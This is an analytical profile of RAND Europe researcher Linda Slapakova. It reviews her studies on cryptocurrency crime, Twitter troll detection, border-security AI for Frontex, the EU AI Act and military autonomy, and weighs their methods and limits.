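# Linda Slapakova: career and research at RAND Europe

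## Education, career and present position

Linda (Lin) Slapakova is a Research Leader at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American policy research organisation RAND, where she leads research on the defence workforce and the armed forces community (serving personnel, reservists, veterans, their families and the bereaved). Her earlier work was broader, and between 2020 and 2022 she co-wrote studies of cryptocurrency, violence against health care, anti-satellite weapons, and artificial intelligence (AI) in border security and at sea.

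The fullest account of her career is a biography from DSEI, a defence trade exhibition in London, which listed her for a panel on 12 September 2025 about the talent and skills that the defence sector needs. According to the biography, she mainly studies defence personnel policy, the experiences and support needs of personnel and veterans, and the effect of service life on military families. Her clients have included the UK Ministry of Defence, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Office for Veterans' Affairs and the Forces in Mind Trust, a charity that funds research on the move from military to civilian life.

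She also worked in support of the Haythornthwaite Review of Armed Forces Incentivisation, which looked for ways to improve how the British forces attract, recruit and keep people, now and into the 2040s. RAND Europe and the consultancy Ernst & Young were research partners to the review. RAND Europe's project summary, *UK Armed Forces Incentivisation in 2035 and beyond*, lists tasks including gathering existing research on recruitment and retention in the UK and its Five Eyes intelligence partners, studying what motivates different groups of personnel, and drawing lessons from how other militaries manage their people. DSEI does not specify which of these tasks were Slapakova's.

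She has a BA in International Affairs from the Brussels School of Governance and an MPhil in International Relations from the University of Oxford. Before joining RAND Europe, she worked in Brussels and the UK, researching peacekeeping, conflict resolution and counterterrorism. Her biographies on DSEI and Encompass, an online magazine on European affairs that has published her work, both list the same three organisations: the Crime Terror Nexus Project, which studied links between crime and terrorism; the Institute for Economics and Peace, which publishes the Global Peace Index; and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Neither biography gives the years of her degrees or jobs, or the subject she worked on at each organisation.

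Slapakova was working on RAND Europe's studies by 6 May 2020, when RAND published the cryptocurrency report with her as third author. In 2021 she was an analyst with RAND Europe and its Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies, according to the author's note to *How the EU Can Overcome Barriers to Using Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND commentary she wrote alone. The centre explores possible futures, including the effects of emerging technologies. She was also an analyst when she wrote *Towards an AI-based Counter-Disinformation Framework*, a blog post for Leiden University. The post dates from 2021 at the latest, because its author's note lists *Human Rights in the Digital Age*, a study published that year, as forthcoming. By September 2025 she was a Research Leader.

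Neither these biographies nor RAND's list of her publications gives a date for her joining RAND Europe or for any promotion. RAND Europe also employs senior analysts, so she may have held another title between 2021 and 2025, but the notes neither confirm nor rule this out.

The Leiden note also lists her specialisms as emerging technologies, security and information threats, and "defence workforce and personnel issues", so personnel research was already part of her job when nearly all her published work was about something else. RAND's list of her publications has 37 entries from 2020 to 2026, several of them summaries or companion volumes of the same project. None of the eleven entries for 2020 and 2021 appears from its title to be mainly about military personnel, whereas all twelve for 2025 and 2026 concern the UK armed forces community.

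### RAND Europe and its defence group

RAND Europe is a not-for-profit organisation with offices in Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague. It is a community interest company in the UK, an international non-profit association in Belgium and a foundation in the Netherlands. It works in several fields, including defence and security, health care, education, employment and emerging technologies.

Outside bodies commission much of RAND Europe's research. Most of Slapakova's clients have been parts of the British state or charities concerned with the armed forces, but those for the studies below also include a cryptocurrency company, the Red Cross and a commission of the US Congress. RAND peer-reviews its research reports and attaches a notice that they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of clients and sponsors. Those safeguards apply to the findings, but the client still has a large part in deciding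 what the researchers study.

RAND Europe, like thousands of other British organisations, has signed the Armed Forces Covenant, the UK government's pledge to support military personnel, veterans and their families. Several of Slapakova's 2025 reports examine how local bodies carry out that pledge.

RAND Europe's defence group appears under different names in different sources. *Researching Violence Against Health Care* (RAND Europe, 2020) lists Ruth Harris as director of "Defence, Security and Infrastructure". A catalogue record for a 2024 report by Thue, Slapakova and colleagues uses the name "Defence and Security", as does the UK Parliament's record of RAND Europe job titles. More recently, RAND has placed Zylex Lopez, one of the group's senior project managers, in "Defence, Security & Justice", but in 2026 RAND Europe's staff list still had James Black as deputy director for "Defence and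 Security".

### Cryptocurrency, health care, Finland and defence budgets

Four studies outside her main fields give an idea of how varied the work of a RAND Europe researcher can be.

The Electric Coin Company, which created the cryptocurrency Zcash, paid RAND for the first study, which investigated whether criminals were using the currency. Zcash began in 2016 as an offshoot of Bitcoin's code. Its users can keep their funds "transparent", with roughly the privacy that Bitcoin offers, or "shielded", which uses a technique called a zero-knowledge proof to let the network confirm that a payment is valid without revealing its details. That added privacy seems well suited to money laundering.

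For *Exploring the use of Zcash cryptocurrency for illicit or criminal purposes* (2020), Silfversten, Favaro and colleagues reviewed academic work and news reports and interviewed cryptocurrency experts from universities and industry. They also counted how often sellers' listings and forum posts mentioned each currency on the dark web, which search engines do not index and users reach through special browsers. Zcash had only a minor presence there. Bitcoin was still dominant, and users also preferred Monero, another privacy-focused currency, to Zcash. The team found no evidence of widespread criminal use of Zcash, whether for laundering money, financing terrorism or trading in illegal goods.

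They offered several explanations. Criminals tend to go where the money is, and so many people already use Bitcoin that it is hard to leave. Some may not understand or trust Zcash's privacy features. The company's efforts to present Zcash as compliant with anti-money-laundering rules may also put them off. The researchers warned that any of this could change, for instance if criminals became more skilled with the technology.

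This was a convenient result for the sponsor. The dark web counts give it some independent support, since RAND did not have to rely on the company's account of its own users. But the counts only cover what people advertise and discuss. The authors stressed that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and that the most successful criminal uses of any technology are the ones nobody detects. That is a serious limit when studying a currency designed to conceal payments. The study supports little more than the claim that Zcash was unpopular on the dark web markets RAND examined around 2020.

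The health care study came out two months later, on 1 July 2020. Elrha, a charity that funds humanitarian research and innovation, published it with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The two had commissioned it for the ICRC's Health Care in Danger initiative, which tries to protect patients, staff and hospitals in conflicts and other emergencies. Slapakova was the fourth of five authors, after Kate Cox, Richard Flint and Marina Favaro and before Ruth Harris. Favaro had also worked with her on Zcash.

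The sponsors wanted to know what research already existed and where to direct new research funding. Cox and colleagues asked what was known about the nature of the violence, its impact and the measures meant to prevent it. They did a structured literature review, with some search terms in Arabic and Chinese, interviewed people who knew the field, and held internal workshops at RAND Europe. They identified 23 research gaps. Some concern the violence itself, such as the perpetrators' motives. Others concern rural areas, conflicts that attract little attention, frequent low-level violence that data collection can miss, and the shortage of evaluations of what works.

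The team ranked the gaps by priority using the Systematic Technology Reconnaissance, Evaluation and Adoption Method (STREAM). RAND developed STREAM so that experts could compare technologies by their likely impact and feasibility, but here the team used it to compare research topics. The sponsors describe the ranking as an initial prioritisation, and it rests on the participants' judgement. It is still a good example of how RAND Europe often applies a method built for one field to another.

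Less is on record about *Enhancing US-Finnish and regional defence cooperation*, an exploratory analysis that RAND lists among her publications for 2021. Finland was not yet in NATO. It joined in 2023, the year after Russia invaded Ukraine, and has since granted US forces access to 15 facilities and areas under a bilateral defence agreement, according to Marine Link's *US to Deepen Military Cooperation with Finland, Despite Scaling Back Elsewhere* (2025). The invasion is enough to explain why cooperation between the two countries went much further within a few years of the study, and there is no sign that the study contributed. RAND Europe kept working on the region. *NATO Enlargement Amidst Russia's War in Ukraine*, by Black, Kleberg and Silfversten, examined what Finland and Sweden bring to the alliance and built on earlier RAND Europe research into Nordic-Baltic cooperation.

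The budgeting study is part of a much larger American project. The US Department of Defense uses a process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) to decide what to buy and pay for it. Critics worried that this process was too slow and rigid to keep up with rival powers and new technology, so Congress set up a commission to examine it, and the commission asked RAND how other countries and other US agencies handle the same job. *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution in Comparative Organizations* (Young, McKernan and colleagues, 2024) covers France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and Sweden in the fifth of its seven volumes. RAND also lists Slapakova as an author of the seventh, an executive summary.

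The five countries cared more about predictable, stable budgets than about agility, although each had some room to adjust when circumstances changed. Their governments and legislatures had little friction over defence budgets, which is a major concern in the American debate. All five had ways to check that money was spent openly and efficiently, but fewer ways to check whether the spending achieved anything. These comparisons are useful, but they do not show that a practice from, say, Singapore would work in Washington, and the volume notes how varied the five political systems are.

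### Team reports and signed articles

Slapakova is listed eighth among the budgeting volume's 21 authors. The list does not show whether she worked on Sweden or Singapore, or how far she agreed with each conclusion. The same is true on a smaller scale of the reports on Zcash and health care, and of most of what she has published. A team report is good evidence of her subjects, methods and collaborators, but weak evidence of her personal opinions.

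She shares responsibility for what these reports contain. In the Zcash report, the six authors thank two RAND reviewers for their advice and accept sole responsibility, as a group, for any errors or omissions. It is therefore fair to say that Slapakova and her co-authors found little sign of criminal use of Zcash, but the report does not show that she personally believes Zcash is safe or that she wrote any particular sentence.

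Articles she wrote alone are better evidence of her views. The May 2021 Encompass commentary on border security and the Leiden blog post on disinformation both deal with AI. Neither appears in RAND's list of her publications, so a reader who relied on that list would miss the clearest statements of her views.

Slapakova's Encompass commentary and her blog post also draw on team research, and both carry her RAND Europe affiliation. The commentary starts from a RAND Europe report on AI for Europe's border and coast guards, and the blog post refers to research on online disinformation that she had co-written the year before. When she repeats a finding from one of those reports, it mainly shows that she thought it important enough to share with a wider audience. Her recommendations are better evidence of her own views. In the Encompass commentary, for example, she writes that AI in border security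 needs comprehensive risk assessments so that it complies with ethical and human rights safeguards. She is the only named author, though her colleagues may well have agreed with her.

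## Machine learning against online disinformation

In 2020 Slapakova worked on a project to identify Russian propagandists on Twitter by the way they wrote. She was the fourth of six authors on the report, which RAND published on 23 June, a week before the study of violence against health care. Kate Cox and Ruth Harris worked on both.

In *Human–machine detection of online-based malign information*, Marcellino, Cox and colleagues (2020) describe a proof of concept for the UK Ministry of Defence, which was looking for ways to improve its analysis of behaviour. They sought to detect trolls who worked for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as American voters around the 2016 US presidential election.

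Disinformation is false information that someone spreads on purpose, whereas people may pass on misinformation in good faith. The team's software checked whether an account's language resembled that of known trolls, not whether its claims were true.

### From a list of trolls to a classifier

The team began with accounts that the US House Intelligence Committee had linked to the agency. A public dataset contained 2,973,371 tweets from 2,848 of these accounts. Researchers at Clemson University had sorted the accounts by hand into categories that included left-wing and right-wing trolls. The team used 775 accounts that posed as supporters of Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. According to the executive summary, the team identified the 775 through its own analysis, but according to the modelling chapter, they came from the existing labelled set.

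The researchers next needed real users to compare with the trolls. They assumed that trolls join the arguments they want to influence, so they extracted typical terms from the trolls' tweets and used them to search for English-language tweets from 2015 to 2017. The search found tweets from about 1.9 million accounts.

A network analysis algorithm then grouped accounts that often interacted with each other. The team ran it once to find communities and again to find clusters of communities. Tweets from the two large clusters showed that one supported Clinton and the other Trump. Together they contained about 1.8 million of the accounts. The communities within each cluster had their own concerns. One on the Clinton side wrote about Black Lives Matter and police brutality, while one on the Trump side used hostile language about immigration and Islam.

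The researchers treated the people in these clusters as authentic liberals and conservatives. They do not describe checking individual accounts, so the authentic group may include undetected trolls.

The classifier used linguistic stance, meaning the attitudes that wording conveys, such as certainty, anger or group loyalty, whereas most text classifiers rely on the words themselves. A dictionary developed at Carnegie Mellon University sorts words and phrases into stance categories. For example, it counts both "illegal immigration" and "murder" as "public vices", or unwelcome things in public life, though they are different topics. Marcellino and colleagues hoped that a classifier trained on stance would recognise the same style of agitation in arguments about other topics. They acknowledge that the dictionary has flaws and that they cannot say how valid it is, but report that it has been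 useful.

The researchers joined each account's tweets, removed links and handles, and split the result into chunks of about 1,000 words. Earlier research had found that language features are fairly stable at that length, less stable at 500 words, and not much more stable at 1,500 or 2,000. The researchers then trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data.

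The team used a simple model, a random forest, although they expected a deep neural network to perform better. Deep neural networks need a lot of data, may fail on new datasets and are hard to interpret. A random forest ranks the features that matter most to its decisions, which helped the researchers learn how the trolls worked so that governments could warn the people being targeted. They saw the simple model as a step towards a more powerful one.

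That choice proved useful in describing the trolls' methods. Left-wing trolls often wrote urgently, in the first person, about injustice and racism. Right-wing trolls used more negative emotion and referred more to everyday life and physical objects such as guns and trucks. Both complained about the state of the world and set "us" against "them".

Clinton's supporters wrote in a fairly uniform way, which made them easier to imitate than Trump's supporters, whose writing was more varied. The trolls copied conservative anger about immigration and terrorism, but not the libertarian style of argument about the Constitution and the courts. Marcellino and colleagues leave open whether the trolls could not imitate that style or chose not to.

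### Accuracy and the problem of rare targets

The model scored 87% at telling trolls from authentic users. It scored 71% on the harder task of sorting accounts into four classes (left-wing trolls, right-wing trolls, liberals and conservatives). It correctly classified 74% each of right-wing trolls and conservatives, 70% of liberals and 69% of left-wing trolls.

The executive summary calls the overall scores "accuracy", but they are F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that are trolls) with recall (the share of trolls that the model flags).

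A score of 87% may be too low for practical use because trolls are rare. For example, if the model correctly classified 87% of trolls and 87% of authentic users, then among the 775 trolls and 1.9 million authentic accounts, it would catch about 674 trolls and wrongly flag about 247,000 real users. Fewer than three in every thousand flagged accounts would be trolls.

The true number of false alarms could be far lower, depending on the mix of trolls and authentic users in the test data, which the modelling chapter does not give. If trolls were as rare in the test as in the full collection, and precision and recall were both 87%, the same screening would wrongly flag about 100 people. The published scores fit either case, so they are not enough to judge whether the tool could safely screen the public.

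*Foreign Interference in the 2020 Election*, a follow-up study from later in 2020 that did not involve Slapakova, reports error counts. Marcellino, Johnson and colleagues adapted the method for the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. They trained several models on tweets from 2015 and 2016 and tested them on text from accounts not included in the training data. About 6% of the test samples came from trolls. They then ran the models on 630,391 accounts that had discussed the coming election between January and May 2020.

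| Model | Authentic samples wrongly flagged (of 66,375) | Troll samples missed (of 4,014) | Share of 2020 accounts labelled as trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance only | 1,676 | 124 | 54% |
| Neural network reading the text | 1,746 | 188 | About 26% |
| Neural network plus stance | 214 | 52 | 47% |
| Neural network plus account data | 4,898 | 336 | About 10% |

On the older tweets, the stance model wrongly flagged 2.5% of authentic samples, far less than the 13% in the illustration. Even so, 30% of its flags were wrong, and a 2.5% error rate across 1.9 million authentic accounts would mean about 48,000 false alarms. Combining stance with a neural network removed most of these errors.

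The results on the 2020 tweets were much worse. The stance model labelled more than half of the accounts as trolls, although the researchers expected the overwhelming majority to be authentic. They thought this was probably because they had trained the models on everything the trolls tweeted, while the new data contained only tweets about the election, and many ordinary partisans sound like trolls in a heated political argument.

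The team therefore chose the model that also used each account's friend, follower and retweet counts. It had the worst test results but seemed to cope best with the new data. They used it to rank accounts by how troll-like they were, then inspected 130 of the highest-ranked by hand and concluded that only two appeared to belong to real people. They had no list of confirmed trolls for 2020 to check their conclusion against. Some of the signs they looked for, such as constant retweeting and extreme partisanship, also fit some genuine enthusiasts.

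Marcellino and colleagues write that the models' high false-positive rate would limit their use for judging individual accounts. The results also weaken the original team's hope that stance would carry over easily from one argument to another. That team had proposed the Brexit debate as a first trial. It had collected tweets from January to March 2019 and mapped the communities, but had not yet tried to find trolls in them.

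In the Ministry of Defence study, Marcellino and colleagues addressed detection and also reviewed ways to make the public more resilient to disinformation, because people often distrust the institutions that correct falsehoods and do not easily give up existing beliefs. They suggested building the detector into online tools that teach people to recognise manipulation.

One of their examples was a media literacy programme that ran in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. People who attended its seminars were 13% more likely than a control group to identify and analyse a fake news story correctly. They also point out a tension in such programmes, which encourage people to question what they read while trying to build trust in the media.

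### Slapakova's commentaries on disinformation

Two days after the study came out, the defence technology news site C4ISRNET published *A Machine Learning Approach Could Help Counter Disinformation* (2020), a RAND commentary by Cox, Slapakova and Marcellino. They linked the work to the COVID-19 pandemic, citing Carnegie Mellon research that bots, or automated accounts, might be responsible for 45% to 60% of the reviewed Twitter activity about the virus. The figure for events such as US elections was 10% to 20%.

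The three researchers suggested turning parts of the model into a general social media monitor, which could help public bodies counter disinformation about COVID-19 and other subjects. This went far beyond what they had tested. The classifier had learned the style of one Russian organisation during one election, and it could not be used to check whether a claim about a virus was true.

Slapakova also discussed the project with Marcellino on RAND's podcast series *Expert Insights*. They talked about how the project combined human analysis with machine learning and how the approach might help with similar problems.

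In a blog post she wrote alone for Leiden University, Slapakova argues that AI helps both attackers and defenders. Simple bots still spread most malign information on social media, she writes, but AI can help attackers choose whom to target and when, write convincing fake posts and make deepfakes, which are realistic but manipulated recordings or images. It can also help defenders find false content and fake accounts faster and more cheaply than people could on their own. She adds that apps could both flag misleading posts and teach users about manipulation.

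She explains that defenders had been slow to adopt these tools because AI models were poor at recognising new falsehoods. Human fact-checkers usually had to identify a false claim before software could look for copies and variations of it. Facebook worked this way during the pandemic.

Models could also reproduce racial or gender prejudices from their training data. Many were too opaque for their developers to explain fully. A false alarm could lead a platform to restrict legitimate speech. Institutions also often lacked people who could manage such systems, interpret their results and understand what they meant for policy.

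Her claim about new falsehoods is dated because she made it before chatbots that can search the web became widely available. These chatbots can look for evidence about a claim that no fact-checker has examined, so a human no longer always has to check it first. Checking new claims is still difficult in the first hours after an event, when there may be little reliable evidence to find.

To address these problems, Slapakova suggests that governments work with platforms and developers on models that account for context better and adapt faster to new disinformation. She wants those building the tools to consider how the tools affect freedom of expression, and to treat AI as part of a wider response that includes teaching digital literacy. She also recommends training for technical staff, particularly in the public sector, and says that simpler, interpretable models could help institutions learn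 to use AI.

She describes linguistic stance as a promising way to help models understand context, and she argues for simple models much as she and her co-authors had in the Ministry of Defence study. The follow-up study gives reason for caution about both ideas. Stance alone produced too many false alarms on new data, and the model with the best test results combined stance with a neural network. She does not discuss the possibility that an institution using a simpler model might have more mistakes to deal with, even if it understood them better.

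### Digital human rights and the information environment

Her concern about free expression is also a theme of *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (Bellasio, Slapakova and colleagues, 2021), a report on which she was the second of five authors. The team looked for projects that the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office could fund to protect human rights as more of life moves online. They focused on capacity-building, which here means helping people and organisations to promote rights or guard against the risks of digital technology.

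The team reviewed published work, though not systematically, and interviewed 16 people from universities, governments, international organisations and civil society. They also held a workshop using STREAM, the RAND method that had helped rank research gaps in the health care study. Only a limited number of experts took part, and the authors advise against reading the workshop's scores in isolation.

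The researchers examined seven rights: privacy, freedom of opinion and expression, peaceful assembly, political participation, free elections, education and health. For most of them, technology brings both benefits and risks. Social media can help people organise politically, for example, but governments can use the same platforms to track their opponents. Online services can improve health care but can also spread medical falsehoods. On privacy, the researchers warn that protecting the content of messages is not enough, because data about who contacts whom can also reveal a person's habits and relationships.

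Bellasio and colleagues sorted the possible projects into four groups. Governance and regulation includes legal campaigns, and technical projects include software for civil society groups. The education group ranges from training for senior officials to hackathons. The last group, strategic communications, covers public awareness campaigns.

They recommended that the Foreign Office stop treating digital rights as separate from other human rights and agree on overall priorities before choosing projects. They also advised adapting each project to local conditions and planning for unintended harm. The advice is sensible, but much of it would apply to almost any aid programme. They describe their recommendations as guiding principles rather than instructions on how to spend the money.

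In 2024 Thue, Slapakova, Megan Hughes, Abby Fraser and Maria Chiara Aquilino published *Cultural and technological change in the future information environment*, a 101-page report. "Information environment" is a military term for information and the people and systems that handle it, so the report's subject is broader than disinformation.

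## AI in border security and on the future battlefield

Slapakova's next large AI project was for Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, which commissioned RAND Europe to find out how Europe's border and coast guards could make the most of AI. The project concerned cameras, drones and passport gates. Frontex has to follow research that could affect border control and keep the EU institutions and member states informed about it.

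*Artificial Intelligence-based Capabilities for the European Border and Coast Guard* (Silfversten, Huxtable and colleagues, 2021), a 167-page report that RAND posted on 30 March 2021, covers the opportunities, requirements and barriers for AI in border security. Slapakova was the third of five authors, before Pauline Paillé and Kevin Martin. Erik Silfversten was also the first author of the Zcash report.

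### The study for Frontex

The team built case studies from interviews and documents, and used horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change that may matter later. They found current or possible uses of AI in most of what border agencies do, including monitoring an area, managing information, identifying people and training staff. Travellers can see some of these systems, such as security gates, while others work in the background, such as software that automates parts of building a machine learning model.

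The researchers then held a workshop using STREAM, this time for its original purpose of comparing technologies. RAND's *How AI can support the European Border and Coast Guard*, a summary of the project, lists nine technology areas. Five concern watching land or sea: surveillance towers, small drones, mixed teams of robots, maritime domain awareness (knowing what is happening at sea) and the analysis of geographical data. The other four are automated border control, object recognition, predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and machine learning optimisation.

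The experts expected all nine to improve the border and coast guard's work at least moderately, and did not think any of the nine faced overwhelming barriers.

This is a limited endorsement, because a technology can fall well short of "overwhelming" and still be expensive, unreliable or unlawful in some uses. The assessment, which the team called initial, records what a group of experts expected, and a workshop cannot show that a surveillance tower improves border security. If every option passes, an agency with a limited budget still has to decide which to buy first.

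Finally, the researchers drew up a roadmap for each technology, setting out what an agency would have to do to adopt it. They based the roadmaps on interviews with technology experts and border staff, internal workshops and desk research.

The team identified several barriers to adopting AI in border security. Algorithms may be biased or open to cyberattack, and systems cost money. Border staff may not understand AI, and their agencies may lack the skills to run it. Companies from outside the EU dominate the supply of some technologies. Ethical, human rights and regulatory issues are also barriers. The researchers expected cheaper systems, simpler interfaces, EU research programmes and growing public acceptance to make adoption easier.

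Frontex asked how to use AI well, so the researchers listed human rights among the barriers to adoption and treated rights mainly as a condition that a system has to meet. They did not ask whether Europe's borders need more surveillance.

They advised Frontex to work on three gaps: differences in knowledge between the groups involved, weaknesses in organisation, culture and expertise, and a lack of evidence. They also outlined five roles the agency could play in shaping border AI and left the choice to Frontex.

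### Slapakova's article on border AI

Seven weeks later, Slapakova published her Encompass commentary, which also names three barriers. Two of them, skills and evidence, closely match gaps in the team report. She replaced the team's other gap, differences in knowledge between groups, with the opacity and possible bias of algorithms, which she put first. The team had mentioned biased algorithms only as one of many technological barriers, so this choice is one of the few places where her own emphasis is visible.

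Slapakova argues that opacity and bias limit how well an AI system works and leave border staff and the public unsure whether they can rely on it.

She notes that public bodies often lack the technical expertise to recognise what AI could do for them. She suggests measures ranging from basic awareness training to recruitment campaigns for specialists.

The third barrier Slapakova identifies is that developers and agencies often evaluate AI in controlled environments, which reveals little about how it would perform in the field. A camera that reliably finds people on a test site may do worse in fog or forest at a border, and an agency that has seen only the test results will not know how much worse. Slapakova also sees an opportunity for Frontex to steer research towards evidence of how AI performs in the field and towards AI that respects human rights.

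She acknowledges critics' concerns that using AI at borders undermines human rights and privacy. In response, she recommends comprehensive risk assessments, which she thinks the AI law proposed by the European Commission a month earlier could encourage. She hopes the law will also build trust, develop skills and bring agencies, developers, universities and policymakers closer together. She writes cautiously, often using "could", but is clearly optimistic about the law. She does not discuss whether some uses of AI at borders should be banned.

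### What the AI Act requires at borders

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many border uses of AI as high-risk, including tools that assess the risk a traveller poses, help officials decide asylum and visa applications, or detect and identify people at the border. It makes an exception for checking travel documents. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. These requirements, as written, are close to what Slapakova had called for.

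The exemptions are large, however. Jones and Lanneau (2025), in *Automating Authority*, a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, criticise several of them:

- Authorities may still use mass biometric surveillance, AI risk assessments and emotion recognition for immigration, asylum and border control.
- The EU's large databases and information systems are exempt until 2030.
- Developers can assess their own systems and conclude that the high-risk safeguards do not apply.
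- Agencies can keep much of their testing and use of AI secret.
- People outside the EU do not get the Act's protections, even though some EU systems are aimed at them.

The exemption for databases matters because eu-LISA, the agency that runs them, is building tools to profile travellers. Jones and Lanneau expect algorithms to profile millions of people who travel to the EU legally.

Part of the explanation is that the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, lobbied to weaken the safeguards. According to a document that Statewatch obtained, the group's efforts led to "important changes" in the position of the EU's member governments, including on remote biometrics and on which systems count as high-risk. Slapakova was writing about a first draft, before most of this happened, but her article leaves out the possibility that the agencies she wanted the law to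 guide would try to loosen it.

As of late 2026, only part of the Act applies. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, but the ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, not borders. The exemption for EU databases has about four years left. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. With that delay, the rules closest to Slapakova's proposal would start more than six years after she made it.

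Other laws still apply alongside the Act. Jones and Lanneau point to possible conflicts with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and expect a lot of litigation, so courts may narrow some of the exemptions.

### The civil liberties criticism

Slapakova and the Statewatch researchers agree that border AI can threaten rights, but they differ on where the threat comes from. She focuses on faults in the technology and in how agencies use it, such as bias, opacity and poor testing, which better assessments might fix.

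Jones and Lanneau think that removing bias from the software would not solve the main problem, because police and immigration authorities already discriminate and AI can make their decisions look objective. Refugees often have no legal way to reach the EU and take dangerous routes to avoid surveillance, so Jones and Lanneau think more surveillance adds to the danger.

A drone that never made mistakes would address most of Slapakova's concerns but few of theirs, because it would be even better at finding people who are trying to claim asylum. A risk assessment could cover that problem too, but only if it included what happens to people after the system finds them.

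Statewatch is a campaigning organisation, and its researchers oppose these policies. They acknowledge that they have found no "smoking guns" and that, to their knowledge, the EU is not yet using some of the most invasive ideas from studies for its institutions, such as assigning asylum seekers to detention centres by algorithm.

Jones and Lanneau also criticise the studies themselves, and name RAND Europe, Deloitte and PwC among the organisations that have done such work on security AI. They argue that these studies mostly lend an appearance of independence to plans that officials have largely settled, partly because the people interviewed tend to be officials. They do not single out the Frontex report. RAND Europe's team did interview border staff and technology experts, who are more likely than migrants or their lawyers to see AI as useful. But the team also wrote about human rights and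 gaps in the evidence, which its client might have preferred to hear less about.

A later trial in Bulgaria shows how hard it is to close those gaps. In August 2025 Frontex coordinated a 60-day pilot on the Turkish border with drones from Shield AI, a Californian company. The drones, which can fly themselves without GPS, sent live video to a command centre and flagged movements to operators.

According to the Pulitzer Center's *American AI Arrives on Fortress Europe's Borders. At What Cost?* (2025), an investigation by four news organisations, Shield AI claimed a "significant reduction" in irregular crossings and crime. Frontex agreed that crossings had fallen, but neither would give a figure.

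This was a field test, as Slapakova had wanted, but it gave the public almost no evidence for judging the drones. Crossings can fall for many reasons, including changes in Turkish policing or people switching routes. Without figures for comparable stretches of border, nobody outside the agency can tell how much the drones contributed.

Field tests also involve people who have not agreed to take part. Frontex said that the pilot had comprehensive safeguards for fundamental rights and that any deterrent effect was indirect. The Commission holds that research pilots fall outside the full legal framework. Niovi Vavoula, a professor of cyber policy at the University of Luxembourg, told the investigation that a system tested on real people is past the pure research stage, so research exceptions should not apply. A stricter rule would make it harder to get the field evidence that Slapakova found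 lacking, but risks would be assessed before the test, when the assessment can still help protect the people involved.

### The 2040 battlefield

RAND also lists Slapakova as an author of a 2021 study for the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. The Parliament's security and defence subcommittee had requested the study. Pataki (2021) summarised the results for the Parliament's research service in *Innovative technologies shaping the 2040 battlefield*.

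The team examined six groups of technologies:

- AI, machine learning and big data
- advanced robotics and autonomous systems
- biotechnology
- technologies for delivering "novel effect", where "effect" is a military term for what a weapon or other action does to its target
- satellites and other space technologies
- interfaces between humans and machines

They also looked at how these technologies might interact with each other and with political, social, economic and environmental trends. For example, several of the technologies collect data, and several others depend on it. How European forces use a technology will depend partly on what their adversaries do with it. The researchers also expected EU countries to adopt new technology in different ways, because they differ in how much they can spend, what they have access to and how they think about strategy.

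The researchers' main conclusion was that technology alone is unlikely to change the battlefield fundamentally. Such change depends more on whether armed forces adapt their organisation, culture and strategic thinking, and on wider social and economic conditions. The researchers expected war to remain unpredictable and human factors important. They also expected technology to blur the line between open warfare and hostile acts short of war, such as some cyberattacks.

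They proposed that the EU and its member states keep investing in a broad range of military capabilities, make their rules and organisations quicker to adapt, and work more closely with industry. Private companies, often from outside the defence sector, develop much of the new technology, and Pataki notes that governments cannot fully control it.

The war in Ukraine is an early test of the conclusion. Tim Sweijs and colleagues at HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, say that the war has transformed the character of land warfare, and they expect four developments from it to last. One is the continuing importance of leadership and good organisation, which fits the 2021 study. The other three are constant surveillance of the battlefield, AI that combines intelligence from many sources, and large numbers of cheap precision weapons such as drones.

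The two accounts are compatible, because armies had to reorganise to use drones well. But almost any outcome would fit the 2021 conclusion that technology does not change war on its own, since technology always needs people and organisations to use it. The conclusion is more useful as advice to a defence ministry that is tempted to buy equipment without changing anything else.

### The Royal Australian Navy

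Slapakova co-wrote four reports that RAND published for the Royal Australian Navy between 2021 and 2022. They cover robotics, autonomous systems and AI, which the Navy calls RAS-AI.

In October 2020, the Royal Australian Navy launched *RAS-AI Strategy 2040*, a 20-year strategy for robotics, autonomous systems and AI. It addresses legal and ethical issues, the need to build trust in autonomous systems, and a control system for them that Australia would own. A separate campaign plan was to add milestones and ways to measure progress. The first RAND report, published in 2021, covered building an evidence base for the strategy. Three more followed in 2022 to support the campaign plan, covering emerging missions and technology trends; innovation; and human-machine teaming and the future workforce.

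Slapakova is the first author of *Supporting the Royal Australian Navy's campaign plan for robotics and autonomous systems* (2022), a 19-page report on missions and technology trends written with Fusaro, James Black and Peter Dortmans. She had not been first author of the team reports on disinformation, digital rights or borders, which suggests she had a larger role in this one.

Human-machine teaming divides a task between people and machines that work on it together. For a navy, this is partly a personnel question, because it affects how many sailors a ship needs and what they must know. The topic is one link between Slapakova's technology research and her later work on the defence workforce.

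A later paper on The Forge, an Australian Defence website for military education, looks at hydrography, the surveying of the seabed and coastal waters. It argues that underwater drones, uncrewed boats and AI analysis will require a fundamental and possibly disruptive change in the Navy's workforce.

### Trust in military AI

Trust is central to human-machine teaming because sailors will not use a system they distrust and may miss the mistakes of one they trust too much. Too much trust is also a risk in border control. Estelle Pannatier of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch told the border investigation that people who take advice from algorithms can become more dependent on them and less critical over time.

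*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a journal article about British, American and Australian military documents, criticises how armed forces use the word "trust". It argues that talk of trust and ethics helps them to develop and adopt military AI while drawing attention away from political questions, such as whom they will use it against and for what purpose. It builds on the work of the scholar Maja Zehfuss, who argues that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war and even made it more violent.

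One of the examples is the Navy's strategy, in which the Navy promises that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities" that act reliably within its legal and ethical obligations. *Trusting technology to wage war* objects that this takes success for granted. The Navy also expects trusted systems to be more accurate and to reduce harm to civilians, which assumes that the technology will work as planned.

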